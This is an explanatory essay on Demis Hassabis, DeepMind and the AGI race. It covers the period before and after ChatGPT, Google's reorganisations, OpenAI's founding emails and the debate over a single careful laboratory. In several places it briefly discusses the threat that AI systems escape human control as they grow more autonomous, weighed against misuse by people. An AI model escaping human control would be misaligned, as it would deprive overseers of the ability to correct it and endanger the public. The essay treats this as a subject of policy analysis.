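# Demis Hassabis's warnings against racing to AGI, before and after ChatGPT

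## Hassabis, DeepMind and the arrival of ChatGPT

Sir Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and ran it until August 2026. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with another Google research group in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis has long warned that a race to build human-level AI would lead developers to neglect safety. When ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, became a worldwide success at the end of 2022, Google set out to catch up, and from April 2023 Hassabis led the unit that built its competing models. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the reorganisation in which he handed over daily management.

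### From chess to DeepMind

Hassabis, who is 50 and grew up in north London, began playing chess at four. At eight he bought his first computer with tournament winnings, and at 17 he programmed *Theme Park*, a video game in which the player runs an amusement park for profit. He took a degree in computer science at Cambridge, founded a games company, Elixir Studios, and then returned to university for a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In a public lecture at the British Museum on 4 November 2015, he explained that he had wanted to understand how the brain handles imagination and memory before starting anything like DeepMind (Bell, 2015, *Will smart machines out-create us?*).

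He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a fellow researcher, and Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend. In the same lecture, he said its aim was to "solve intelligence" and then to use the result "to help us solve everything else". He compared the company, which then had almost 150 research scientists, to the Apollo programme. The scientists tested their programs on games because the score showed whether a change had helped. One of their early systems learned overnight to play the Atari game *Breakout* better than people do. In March 2016 another, AlphaGo, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game with too many possible positions for earlier methods to handle.

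With AlphaFold, DeepMind moved from games to biology. A protein is a long string of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what the protein does. Researchers had tried since the 1970s to predict the shape from the string. In 2020 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper presented AlphaFold2, which has since predicted the structure of nearly all the 200 million proteins that researchers have identified. The two shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024). The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. Before ChatGPT, DeepMind was thus known for its research, and none of these systems was a consumer product.

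Google paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind in January 2014. A member of the audience at the British Museum accused Hassabis of having "taken the Yankee dollar". He answered that he had sold partly because senior people at Google liked the idea of an ethics committee, and that DeepMind had already ruled out military and intelligence uses. The exclusion did not last, and by 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. In an interview published on 27 April 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised for the chance to reach his life's goal. "No, I don't think so," he replied, citing a more dangerous world and the spread of freely available models. Perrigo's less charitable reading was that only a few technology giants own the computing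 power Hassabis needs, which gives Google leverage over him. The episode shows that a condition Hassabis obtained at the sale could later be abandoned, although it concerns how Google may use the technology and has no direct bearing on the speed of development.

### AGI, races and corner-cutting

Hassabis's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In the 2015 lecture he contrasted this with narrow systems, which do only the task engineers built them for. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not play noughts and crosses, because its programmers had given it knowledge only of chess. As a test for AGI, Hassabis asks whether a machine with the information Einstein had in the 1900s could have come up with general relativity.

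Others in the industry use "AGI" to mean a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than people do. A machine could meet that definition without being able to make scientific discoveries, so two executives who predict AGI by the same year may be predicting different things. Hassabis himself has come to expect AGI much sooner. On 4 November 2015 he told his audience that human-level AI was "many decades away". In the April 2025 interview he said "maybe we're five to 10 years out", but insisted that his definition had not changed.

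In that interview he also warned that people with bad intentions could use a powerful system to cause harm, for example by having it look for toxins instead of cures. He feared, too, that the systems could escape human control as they become more autonomous. He told Perrigo that nobody knows yet how large that danger is, and that researchers should measure it and deal with it "ahead of time".

Work of this kind takes time, and developers in a race have less of it. A race here means a contest in which developers hurry because a rival may get there first, even where hurrying reduces safety. Suppose a company has finished training a model and could spend two more months probing it for dangerous abilities. If nobody else is close, the delay does the company little harm. If a competitor is about to release something similar, the company may lose its customers in those two months, so its managers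 have a reason to make do with three weeks. That would be corner-cutting, which means dropping or shortening safety work because it slows a developer down. Speed alone does not prove corner-cutting, because a company can also go faster by buying more chips, or by merging two teams that had been duplicating each other's work, without changing its tests.

Hassabis has framed his warning around an old Facebook motto, "move fast and break things". Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the motto to investors when the company filed to go public, in the *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO* (1 February 2012). He argued that growing companies slow down too much because they come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. "If you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough," he wrote, in a passage CBS News reprinted in *CEO Zuckerberg*. In practice,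 according to AP, Facebook's engineers would sometimes tolerate bugs or release products that were not ready. Zuckerberg dropped the motto in 2014 because fixing the bugs "was slowing us down".

In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Perrigo: "I would advocate *not* moving fast and breaking things." He likened some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Releasing first made some sense at Facebook, where engineers could usually repair a faulty feature after users complained. Hassabis's warning is strongest if, as his comparison implies, some failures of advanced AI would be beyond repair.

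### ChatGPT and the threat to Google

OpenAI, a San Francisco start-up then about seven years old, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or request in ordinary language, and ChatGPT writes an answer. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which word comes next.

ChatGPT was built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had already finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI then trained it for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI used those rankings to build a scoring model and adjusted the chatbot until its answers scored well.

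The company offered ChatGPT free as a "research preview" and acknowledged that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and sometimes followed harmful instructions. OpenAI called its approach "iterative deployment", which meant releasing a system, learning from how people used it, and applying the lessons to the next one. This partly resembles Facebook's motto, since users encounter the faults before the developer has fixed them. But OpenAI also described work it had done before the release, including training that had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful answers, and a filter to block some kinds of unsafe content.

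Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, a level that took TikTok nine months to reach and Instagram about two and a half years, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI that same month.

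ChatGPT threatened Google's main source of revenue. In the last quarter of 2021, search and related services brought in $43.3 billion of Alphabet's $75.3 billion in revenue, or 57 per cent. Google earns this mostly by showing advertisements to people who are looking something up, and a chatbot that answers their questions directly gives them a reason to go elsewhere. By 2 February 2023, BNN Bloomberg (2023) was reporting that new entrants might be attacking the search business and that Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google had its own conversational language model, LaMDA, which had made news in 2022 when one of the company's engineers called it sentient, but it had not released a chatbot to the general public.

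Alphabet then counted DeepMind among its "Other Bets", ventures outside Google's main business. According to the same accounts, these ventures together took in $181 million that quarter and made an operating loss of $1.45 billion. Whatever Hassabis thought about the proper pace of AI, his laboratory belonged to a company that depended on revenue from search.

### Who was responsible for what inside Google

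Until April 2023 Hassabis did not run the teams that built Google's chatbot. DeepMind, whose staff were in London, was "a semi-autonomous unit", as he put it on 4 November 2015. Google had its own research group, Google Brain, within the larger Google Research division. The Next Web noted that DeepMind and Brain had become rivals. Products for the public came from other parts of the company. Bard, Google's first answer to ChatGPT, ran on LaMDA when Google announced it on 6 February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported.

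DeepMind was never completely separate from Google's products, even before the merger. Starting in January 2023, Alphabet reported DeepMind under the group's corporate costs instead of Other Bets, "reflecting its increasing collaboration" with Google's businesses. On the earnings call that February, management told investors that DeepMind had been working more and more with groups inside Google "over the past few years" (Alphabet, *2022 Q4 Earnings Transcript*). The accounting change is weak evidence of who made which decisions.

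Google merged DeepMind and Brain on 20 April 2023, and Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race. In his note to staff that day, which Google published as *Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), Hassabis wrote that building general AI "safely and responsibly" required the new unit "to work with greater speed".

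Even then, Hassabis did not control all of Google's AI work. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, put him in charge of developing the company's most capable general AI systems. But Pichai named Jeff Dean, a veteran Google engineer, as chief scientist, reporting to Pichai himself, and gave Dean the most important technical projects. The first was a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of input, which became the Gemini family. Google's work on responsible AI stayed in Google Research under another executive, James Manyika, according to the same announcement, Pichai and Hassabis's *Google DeepMind*.

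Two later changes widened Hassabis's remit. In April 2024 Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, moved the remaining model-building teams and the responsible-AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, to bring safety staff closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had gone to a central Trust and Safety group outside Hassabis's unit. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* records that the chatbot, by then also called Gemini, still belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division that ran search and advertising. The chatbot's team came under Hassabis only on 17 October 2024. Pichai (2024) wrote in *The AI opportunity* that one reason for the move was to "enable fast deployment of our new models".

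| Period | Who built the models behind the chatbot | Who ran the chatbot | Where Google Research's responsible-AI teams sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 April 2023 | Google's own teams | Google's product teams | Google Research |
| 20 April 2023 to April 2024 | Google DeepMind under Hassabis, with Dean heading the main technical projects | Knowledge & Information | Google Research |
| April to October 2024 | Google DeepMind under Hassabis | Knowledge & Information | Google DeepMind |
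| 17 October 2024 to August 2026 | Google DeepMind under Hassabis | Google DeepMind under Hassabis | Google DeepMind |

What Hassabis can fairly be held responsible for therefore depends on the date. When Google announced Bard, other people ran both the chatbot and the model behind it, so a critic who blames him for that launch needs evidence that he took part in it. He was responsible for the Gemini models from the start, though he shared that responsibility with Dean at first. A year and a half later, he also became responsible for how Google offered those models to the public in its chatbot.

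Google's effort to catch up succeeded. By May 2026 it counted 900 million regular users of Gemini, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Hassabis, who had warned against racing, had by then led one of the main competitors for more than three years, and people disagree about what that shows. He says that others started the race, while his critics say it had been easy for DeepMind to be cautious when it was ahead.

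## Hassabis's own account: others started the race

Hassabis says he wanted to build AGI slowly but lost the chance when ChatGPT succeeded. He gave his fullest account to Cleo Abram on her programme Huge Conversations, probably around March 2026, since he placed AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol "almost exactly 10 years ago". He gave a shorter account at Stanford's business school, in conversation with the university's president, Jonathan Levin, in the week of a large Google conference. McDowell (2026) published the transcript on 18 June. In both interviews Hassabis is gentler on OpenAI than one might expect, given that he thinks a rival upset his plans.

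### A CERN for AGI

Midway through her interview, Abram read Hassabis his August 2025 remark to The Guardian that, if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". She added a short history of DeepMind, in which ChatGPT's success pulled a scientific company into consumer products, and asked what the world had gained and lost. "I think that's exactly right," he answered. He was agreeing with all of her friendly summary at once, but he did not soften the Guardian remark, and he went on to explain what he would have done instead.

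In Hassabis's ideal world, the best scientists would have collaborated in "a kind of CERN-like effort". CERN is a European particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund jointly and physicists from many countries share. The AI researchers would have criticised one another's ideas and made sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. Hassabis acknowledged to Abram that this might have taken "a decade or even two decades longer", and at Stanford he put the delay at perhaps ten years.

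If AGI will cure diseases, a ten-year delay would mean that some people die whom it could have saved. Hassabis answers this objection with the second half of his plan. While the central project went ahead carefully, researchers would have used its methods to build narrow systems for particular problems, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. The public could then have had new medicines, materials and energy sources without waiting for AGI. The harm from the delay therefore depends on how much good narrow systems can do by themselves.

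AlphaFold shows that they can do some. More than three million scientists use it, Hassabis told Abram, and researchers on neglected diseases such as malaria can now start looking for drugs without first working out the structures of the proteins involved. But protein folding suited AI unusually well. Biologists had spent fifty years determining about 150,000 structures by experiment, which gave DeepMind examples to learn from and a clear way to check its answers, and many medical problems offer neither. When Hassabis spoke to Abram, more than five years after AlphaFold2, drugs that researchers had developed with its help had reached clinical trials, and he still expected to wait a few years for results.

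At Stanford, Hassabis complained that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" by now. There might be, if the industry had not put so many of its best people to work on chatbots. But problems as tractable as protein folding may be rare, in which case developing AI more slowly would have had greater drawbacks than he acknowledges.

### What ChatGPT changed

Hassabis starts his explanation of what went wrong with a technical surprise. He and his colleagues had expected language to be hard, and thought AI would need one, two or three more breakthroughs before it could cope with concepts and abstractions. Instead, transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers had invented, learned most of this from text on the internet, and further training on human testers' feedback helped with the rest. They did not first have to act in the world through a robot or a simulation. Hassabis told Levin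 that this was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years. *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, quotes him making a similar point, that a model could have taken in fourteen trillion words and the result could still have been "pathetic".

While AGI still needed several new ideas, a laboratory full of good scientists had the advantage, and a rival could not overtake it just by spending more. Once a known method unexpectedly kept improving with more computing power, any company with enough capital could compete, and it would have a product to sell. Hassabis said at Stanford that language models became "a very important commercial technology that could be scaled with engineering and money".

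Hassabis told Abram that DeepMind and the other leading laboratories had been "playing around with" the same methods, "and fair play to OpenAI" for scaling them up and releasing the result to the public. He believed OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a research experiment, and said that nobody, himself included, had foreseen how popular it would be. People who build a system are very aware of its flaws, he said, and he had not realised that the public would find a use for a chatbot that made things up, but they used it to summarise documents and brainstorm. He describes OpenAI as having discovered something about the public that its competitors had missed and then had to respond to, and does not accuse it of recklessness here.

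Hassabis regrets the response. He told Abram that the industry is in a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into currently". At Stanford he called it probably "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been, and "pretty life or death" for the companies. The rivalry between the United States and China adds a second race. The words "locked into" imply that a company that stopped to take more care would lose ground without slowing anybody else, and therefore that Hassabis can take part in the race while disapproving of it.

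He had warned about racing a year earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, without explaining how the race began. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he argued that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them. The American and British governments had refused to sign the summit's communiqué. "There seems to be less cooperation," he said. "That doesn't bode well." He focused on competition between nations and said little about Google as a competitor, though it had been trying to overtake OpenAI for two years.

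### Tanks on the lawn

Hassabis used stronger language with his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby. At the book's launch, Mallaby recalled visiting him "right after the ChatGPT announcement" and asking how he felt. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis replied, "This is war. They have parked the tanks on our front lawn." The quotes come from an uncorrected transcript of the launch, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*.

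Mallaby's book dates the remark about five months later, according to a LessWrong reviewer who quotes the passage in *Book review*. In that version, Hassabis says "This is wartime," and the tanks belong to "OpenAI and Microsoft". In a third version, in TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he makes the remark in the week when Mallaby first proposed the book, with ChatGPT already a sensation. But in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby dated his proposal to early November 2022, before ChatGPT came out. If he remembered that date correctly, the third version cannot be right. Hassabis may have used the image twice. If he didn't, the book's version deserves more trust than the anecdotes, because Mallaby had time to check it against his notes.

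How to interpret the remark depends on its date. In December 2022 Hassabis would have been reacting to a challenge to his parent company, whereas five months after ChatGPT's release Google was putting him in charge of its response. Whichever date is correct, the remark is the evidence closest in time to the events, and it fits his later claim that somebody else moved first. It fits less well with the picture of him as a reluctant participant, because the image of tanks parked on a lawn suggests an intrusion on someone's territory, and Hassabis seems to have felt that the territory was Google's.

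### The benefits he concedes

When Abram asked about gains as well as losses, Hassabis named several gains. He said progress is now "at lightning speed", which helps the good uses of AI as much as the bad ones. Anyone can use systems that are "perhaps only three to six months behind what is in the labs". He welcomed this because it spreads access widely and because he thinks society will adjust better to AI in small steps than to the sudden arrival of AGI. He also said that a company cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have tried it, however good the company's own tests are.

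That admission is awkward for the CERN plan, whose main attraction was that scientists would understand each step before taking the next. If they can learn how a system behaves only by giving it to the public, ten or twenty years of closed research would have left them without some of the evidence they needed. OpenAI made a similar case for "iterative deployment" in 2022. A CERN for AI could have run large public trials, or released its narrow systems and learned from those, but Hassabis did not try to reconcile the plan with his admission when he spoke to Abram.

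Hassabis still sees serious downsides to the race. "The pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it," he said at Stanford. *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he told an audience of 1,000 at the London launch of Mallaby's book that he had a "gnawing feeling" that bringing AGI safely into the world mattered more than the commercial race. He had also told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward, if TBPN Digest summarises their conversation correctly. He told Abram he was a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer" who had to "deal with the world as we find it".

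### How much of this rests on his word

All of these statements except the remark about tanks date from 2025 and 2026. By then Hassabis was running one of the leading competitors in the race he deplored, and he had good reason to prefer a history in which he joined it late and unwillingly. He may well believe that history. But his claim that he would have chosen a slower path can't be checked directly, because it is about something that never happened. The best available evidence would be signs that he had the same preference before ChatGPT.

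Mallaby's book is the obvious place to look. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred other people. They included rivals and an estranged co-founder, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026). He did not interview Sam Altman. The book is not strictly an authorised biography. Hassabis could read the draft and comment on it, but Mallaby told him he was "not promising to change a comma". Hassabis disliked a chapter about his long effort to take DeepMind out of Google, but Mallaby printed it anyway.

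Still, he admired his subject. "I love it and I love Demis," he told Ferriss, recalling how he chose the topic. Hassabis had him read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who saves humanity from alien invaders, and then told him over dinner that this was how he saw himself. In The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man*, a reviewer notes that the book often returns to a cosy pub near Hassabis's family home, and suspects the setting is meant to make him look grounded beside Altman and Elon Musk.

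Mallaby also has weaker evidence for Hassabis's sincerity about safety than he seems to think. He told his New York audience that he had not accepted a story uncritically, and as proof told a charming anecdote in which Hassabis listens politely at a children's party while a publisher explains to him how to build AI. The anecdote shows that Hassabis is polite, but not that he is sincere about safety.

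Hassabis urged caution before ChatGPT set off the race. He gave Perrigo his warning against moving fast and breaking things in November 2022, so it could not have been an excuse for that race. DeepMind's earlier work is also evidence for part of the plan he describes. DeepMind turned to protein folding straight after beating Lee Sedol in 2016 and gave the results away, which is what Hassabis means when he says the CERN idea "was my vision for it because that's what we were doing". But neither the warning nor the work included any mention of taking an extra decade over AGI, and DeepMind's founding aim of solving intelligence and then everything else did not concern pace either.

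The main support for Hassabis's account of a single great laboratory comes from Mallaby. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists "in a secluded research center" to produce a safe superintelligence, and that the idea came up periodically in conversation. Hassabis evidently did not invent the idea for Abram. But Mallaby compares it to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Physicists from dozens of countries work at CERN and publish what they find, whereas the Manhattan Project kept its work from the public and from rival powers. Both concentrate talent, but they differ in who would be in control. An outsider might trust a CERN with AGI and be alarmed by a secluded centre that Hassabis had convened himself. In his recent interviews, Hassabis mentions only CERN, the more reassuring model.

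There is fairly good evidence that Google held back LaMDA before ChatGPT, but the evidence for its motive is weaker. According to TBPN Digest, a third-hand source, Google held back working prototypes in 2022 because it feared that their invented answers would damage its reputation for reliable information, and Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public proved more tolerant than the company had expected. Nothing in this account suggests that Google was waiting for scientists to understand each step towards AGI.

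DeepMind may also have been slow for reasons that had little to do with patience. The LessWrong reviewer thinks that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve with size, and quotes Mallaby on how Hassabis and his colleagues "disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering-led". According to the podcast Unsupervised Learning's notes to an interview with Mallaby, Hassabis missed ChatGPT because he spread DeepMind's research across every promising direction. Both explanations are consistent with his own admission that language took him by surprise, and they weaken the case that he had no chatbot because he chose not to build one.

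Mallaby agrees with Hassabis that ChatGPT was the turning point, after which "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". The LessWrong reviewer, drawing on the book, adds that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic, another AI company, was about to launch a similar product. If so, OpenAI was already racing to beat a rival when it released ChatGPT. This partly supports Hassabis's claim that others started the race, since neither company was his, but it also means the race began earlier than his interviews suggest. Mallaby traces it back as far as OpenAI's founding in 2015.

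Hassabis partly acknowledges this. He told Levin that he had been "very worried" about a race 10 or 15 years earlier, as more technology leaders came to see how important AI would be. But Mallaby said in New York that DeepMind was "way ahead" of OpenAI in its early years and did not really worry about it until ChatGPT. Both accounts can be true, since Hassabis could have feared what a race would do to the world while feeling quite sure that he would win it.

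## The critics' account: DeepMind favoured caution while it was ahead

Hassabis's critics start from that confidence. They say DeepMind could be patient because nobody else was close for most of its first decade. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and OpenAI's other founders believed that DeepMind meant to be the only serious contender for AGI, and they created a rival because this alarmed them. More recent critics, mostly people who work on AI safety or write about it, object less to DeepMind's early lead than to what Hassabis did after Google lost it. They think he gave up his caution to compete.

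### One project instead of a race

The secluded research centre that Hassabis described to Mallaby was part of a larger idea. *Book review* quotes a passage in which Mallaby says Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton", a project so far ahead that nobody else can build AGI before it, offered the best chance of safe AI. Such a project would have no rival to hurry it. If something frightened its scientists, they could stop without having to persuade another laboratory to do the same.

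Whatever Hassabis's motives, the plan has a weakness. It works only while everyone else stays out, and the project can discourage them only by hiring the best people and staying ahead. To people who distrust the leader, this looks exactly like a company trying to win, and the better the plan goes, the more reason they have to start a competing project.

In 2015 Hassabis called DeepMind an "Apollo programme" and a "Manhattan project". He was probably thinking of their scale and the talent they brought together, but both were also races, so neither comparison would have reassured someone already nervous about Google. The United States went to the Moon to get there before the Soviet Union. It built the atomic bomb because physicists feared that Germany would have one first, and it kept working on the bomb even after Germany surrendered.

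DeepMind was ahead, at least in the eyes of its competitors. *The superhero of artificial intelligence* (Burton-Hill, 2016) presented Hassabis as the head of Google's project to build software more powerful than the human brain. Two years later, *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018) described DeepMind as "leading the race to develop artificial intelligence". Newspaper profiles flatter their subjects, but rivals said much the same. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed under questioning in September 2025 that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015. As late as October 2020, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars", in a message listed by Internal Tech Emails (2026). Altman wanted billions in funding, which gave him some reason to exaggerate DeepMind's strength, but nothing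 suggests that he did.

### The emails behind OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI", using the same comparison as Hassabis for a project meant to beat Google, Hassabis's employer. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's own blog posts.

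OpenAI's founders, like DeepMind's, expected a board to restrain them. On 24 June Altman sent Musk details of the plan. The new laboratory would use general AI for "individual empowerment", safety would be "a first-class requirement", and five people, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By 20 November Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to an email that OpenAI has published.

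Hassabis felt that Musk had cheated him. DeepMind's safety board reportedly met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. By Mallaby's account, the two men learned there what DeepMind intended to do and used that knowledge "to double-cross him". But the emails show that Musk had agreed to the outline of a rival by 24 June, so if the meeting came later, it can't have given him the idea. The meeting would then matter less, but Musk's behaviour would be worse, because he was already planning a rival when he attended.

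The emails also show that fear of DeepMind soon had OpenAI racing, almost seven years before ChatGPT. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On 19 February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year, and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

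This supports the critics' point that DeepMind's lead helped bring its main competitor, OpenAI, into being, which complicates any account in which the trouble begins with ChatGPT in 2022. But it also supports Hassabis, because OpenAI was the one hurrying. Founding DeepMind in 2010 was not racing, because it had no comparable rival then.

DeepMind did compete with OpenAI for staff. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He added that DeepMind's people had been cornering researchers at a conference. Altman was passing on hearsay about a competitor while asking to raise salaries. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* concludes only that DeepMind "seemingly didn't welcome the competition". Musk testified in September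 2025 that Hassabis and Google's two founders had done everything they could to keep Ilya Sutskever, the researcher OpenAI most wanted. Most employers would have done the same for a scientist of his standing. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised every founding employee's salary by $100,000, so the contest made research more expensive. The emails do not show DeepMind cutting any safety work to win it.

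Musk and Altman had been telling interviewers that OpenAI would give its research away. On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk his own objection, writing that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem". He said there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous and in fact may increase the risk to the world", linked to an essay that made the case, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. One compilation had printed the email with the sender's name blacked out, but Internal Tech Emails prints it in full.

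Sutskever replied within OpenAI that the essay described a scenario in which AI might improve very suddenly and a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, he explained, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever conceded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI, and that sharing everything was useful "for recruitment purposes" in the meantime.

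Hassabis was therefore privately warning a competitor about safety nearly seven years before ChatGPT. The email is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he has told an interviewer since. But a market leader might also be expected to write such an email, since published research helps whoever is behind. The email was about openness, and Hassabis didn't ask OpenAI to slow down or offer to do so himself.

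### What the rivals wanted

Musk and Altman had their own reasons for wanting a second laboratory. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it in early 2014, but Hassabis chose Google, mainly because it could promise enough computing power. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and that, if he could not build AI himself, "he wanted nobody to do so". Altman, the defendant in a 2026 trial, testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The jury found for Altman's side on 18 May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

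Altman may also have been ambitious. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes an undated note from the court file that mentions "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first" and later adds that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad". Whoever wrote it was thinking about winning as well as safety. PC Gamer attributes the note to Altman and guesses that "brain" refers to neural chips, though Google Brain seems much more likely.

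Some of the fear was about Google. Musk told the jury that OpenAI's story began when the Google co-founder Larry Page insulted him by calling him a "speciesist", according to Fortune (2026). By Musk's account, Page was unconcerned by the thought of AI wiping out humanity. Musk was also suspicious of Hassabis himself. Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, told him she saw "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, but Musk doubted that he could do it.

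Hassabis might have had rivals whatever he did. The sale to Google made the suspicion worse, but Musk had wanted DeepMind for himself before the sale, and he would probably still have worried about an independent DeepMind with the same lead.

A serious disagreement about which danger matters most underlay the personal quarrels. If the main danger is that an AI system escapes human control, one careful project could well be safer than several, because each additional laboratory can make the fatal mistake and gives the others a reason to hurry. But a single project is the worst arrangement if the main danger is that somebody uses an obedient system to dominate everyone else. Brockman defended the second view in answers he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016, arguing that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. Sutskever later applied the argument to Musk.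 In September 2017 he wrote that OpenAI's leaders shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to design OpenAI in a way that could let Musk become a dictator instead.

Hassabis worries about both dangers. His plan dealt with the first and left the second to whoever would supervise the single project.

### The ethics board and the bid for independence

That was supposed to be the job of the ethics board, which Google promised to set up as a condition of the 2014 sale, along with the ban on military uses. According to *Book review*, Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board. In 2019 The Economist reported that the board would own any AGI that DeepMind created. If that was accurate, Hassabis had won a remarkable concession, because Google had paid hundreds of millions of pounds for DeepMind but would not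 own the most valuable product it might create.

In the spring of 2016, Hassabis told Technology Review, for its profile *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the names of the committee's members would probably come out "shortly". He also said that DeepMind's engineers did not need the committee's advice yet, because "we're nowhere near anything we would be worried about", and that the aim for the time being was to get everyone up to speed. Five years later, outsiders still did not know who the members were. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since written that the committee held one informal meeting in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it.

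Hassabis's reason for not using the board was sensible in 2016, when he thought human-level AI was decades away. But a board that never meets cannot gain authority, and DeepMind might have to rely on it at short notice. The critics' charge against the single-project plan is strongest on this point, because Hassabis was asking the world to trust one laboratory when the only body meant to make it trustworthy scarcely existed.

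For years DeepMind negotiated with Google for more independence. Hassabis and his co-founders suggested giving it the same legal structure as a non-profit, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. Google refused, pointing to the money it had put into DeepMind, which had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. From then on, a Google council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. A DeepMind spokesperson said that it had "explored different structures" and still enjoyed "operational autonomy".

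The failed talks are good evidence in Hassabis's favour. At the height of DeepMind's lead, when he had no need to impress anyone, he was asking for roughly what OpenAI's founders had said they wanted, a laboratory that no company controlled. Still, independence from Google would have changed who ran the single project without giving rivals any share in it. It would not necessarily have slowed anything down either, as OpenAI's history as a non-profit suggests. Hassabis stayed at Google, with less formal protection than he had thought necessary. Kirsch writes that after the talks he decided to put the same energy into building "real trust".

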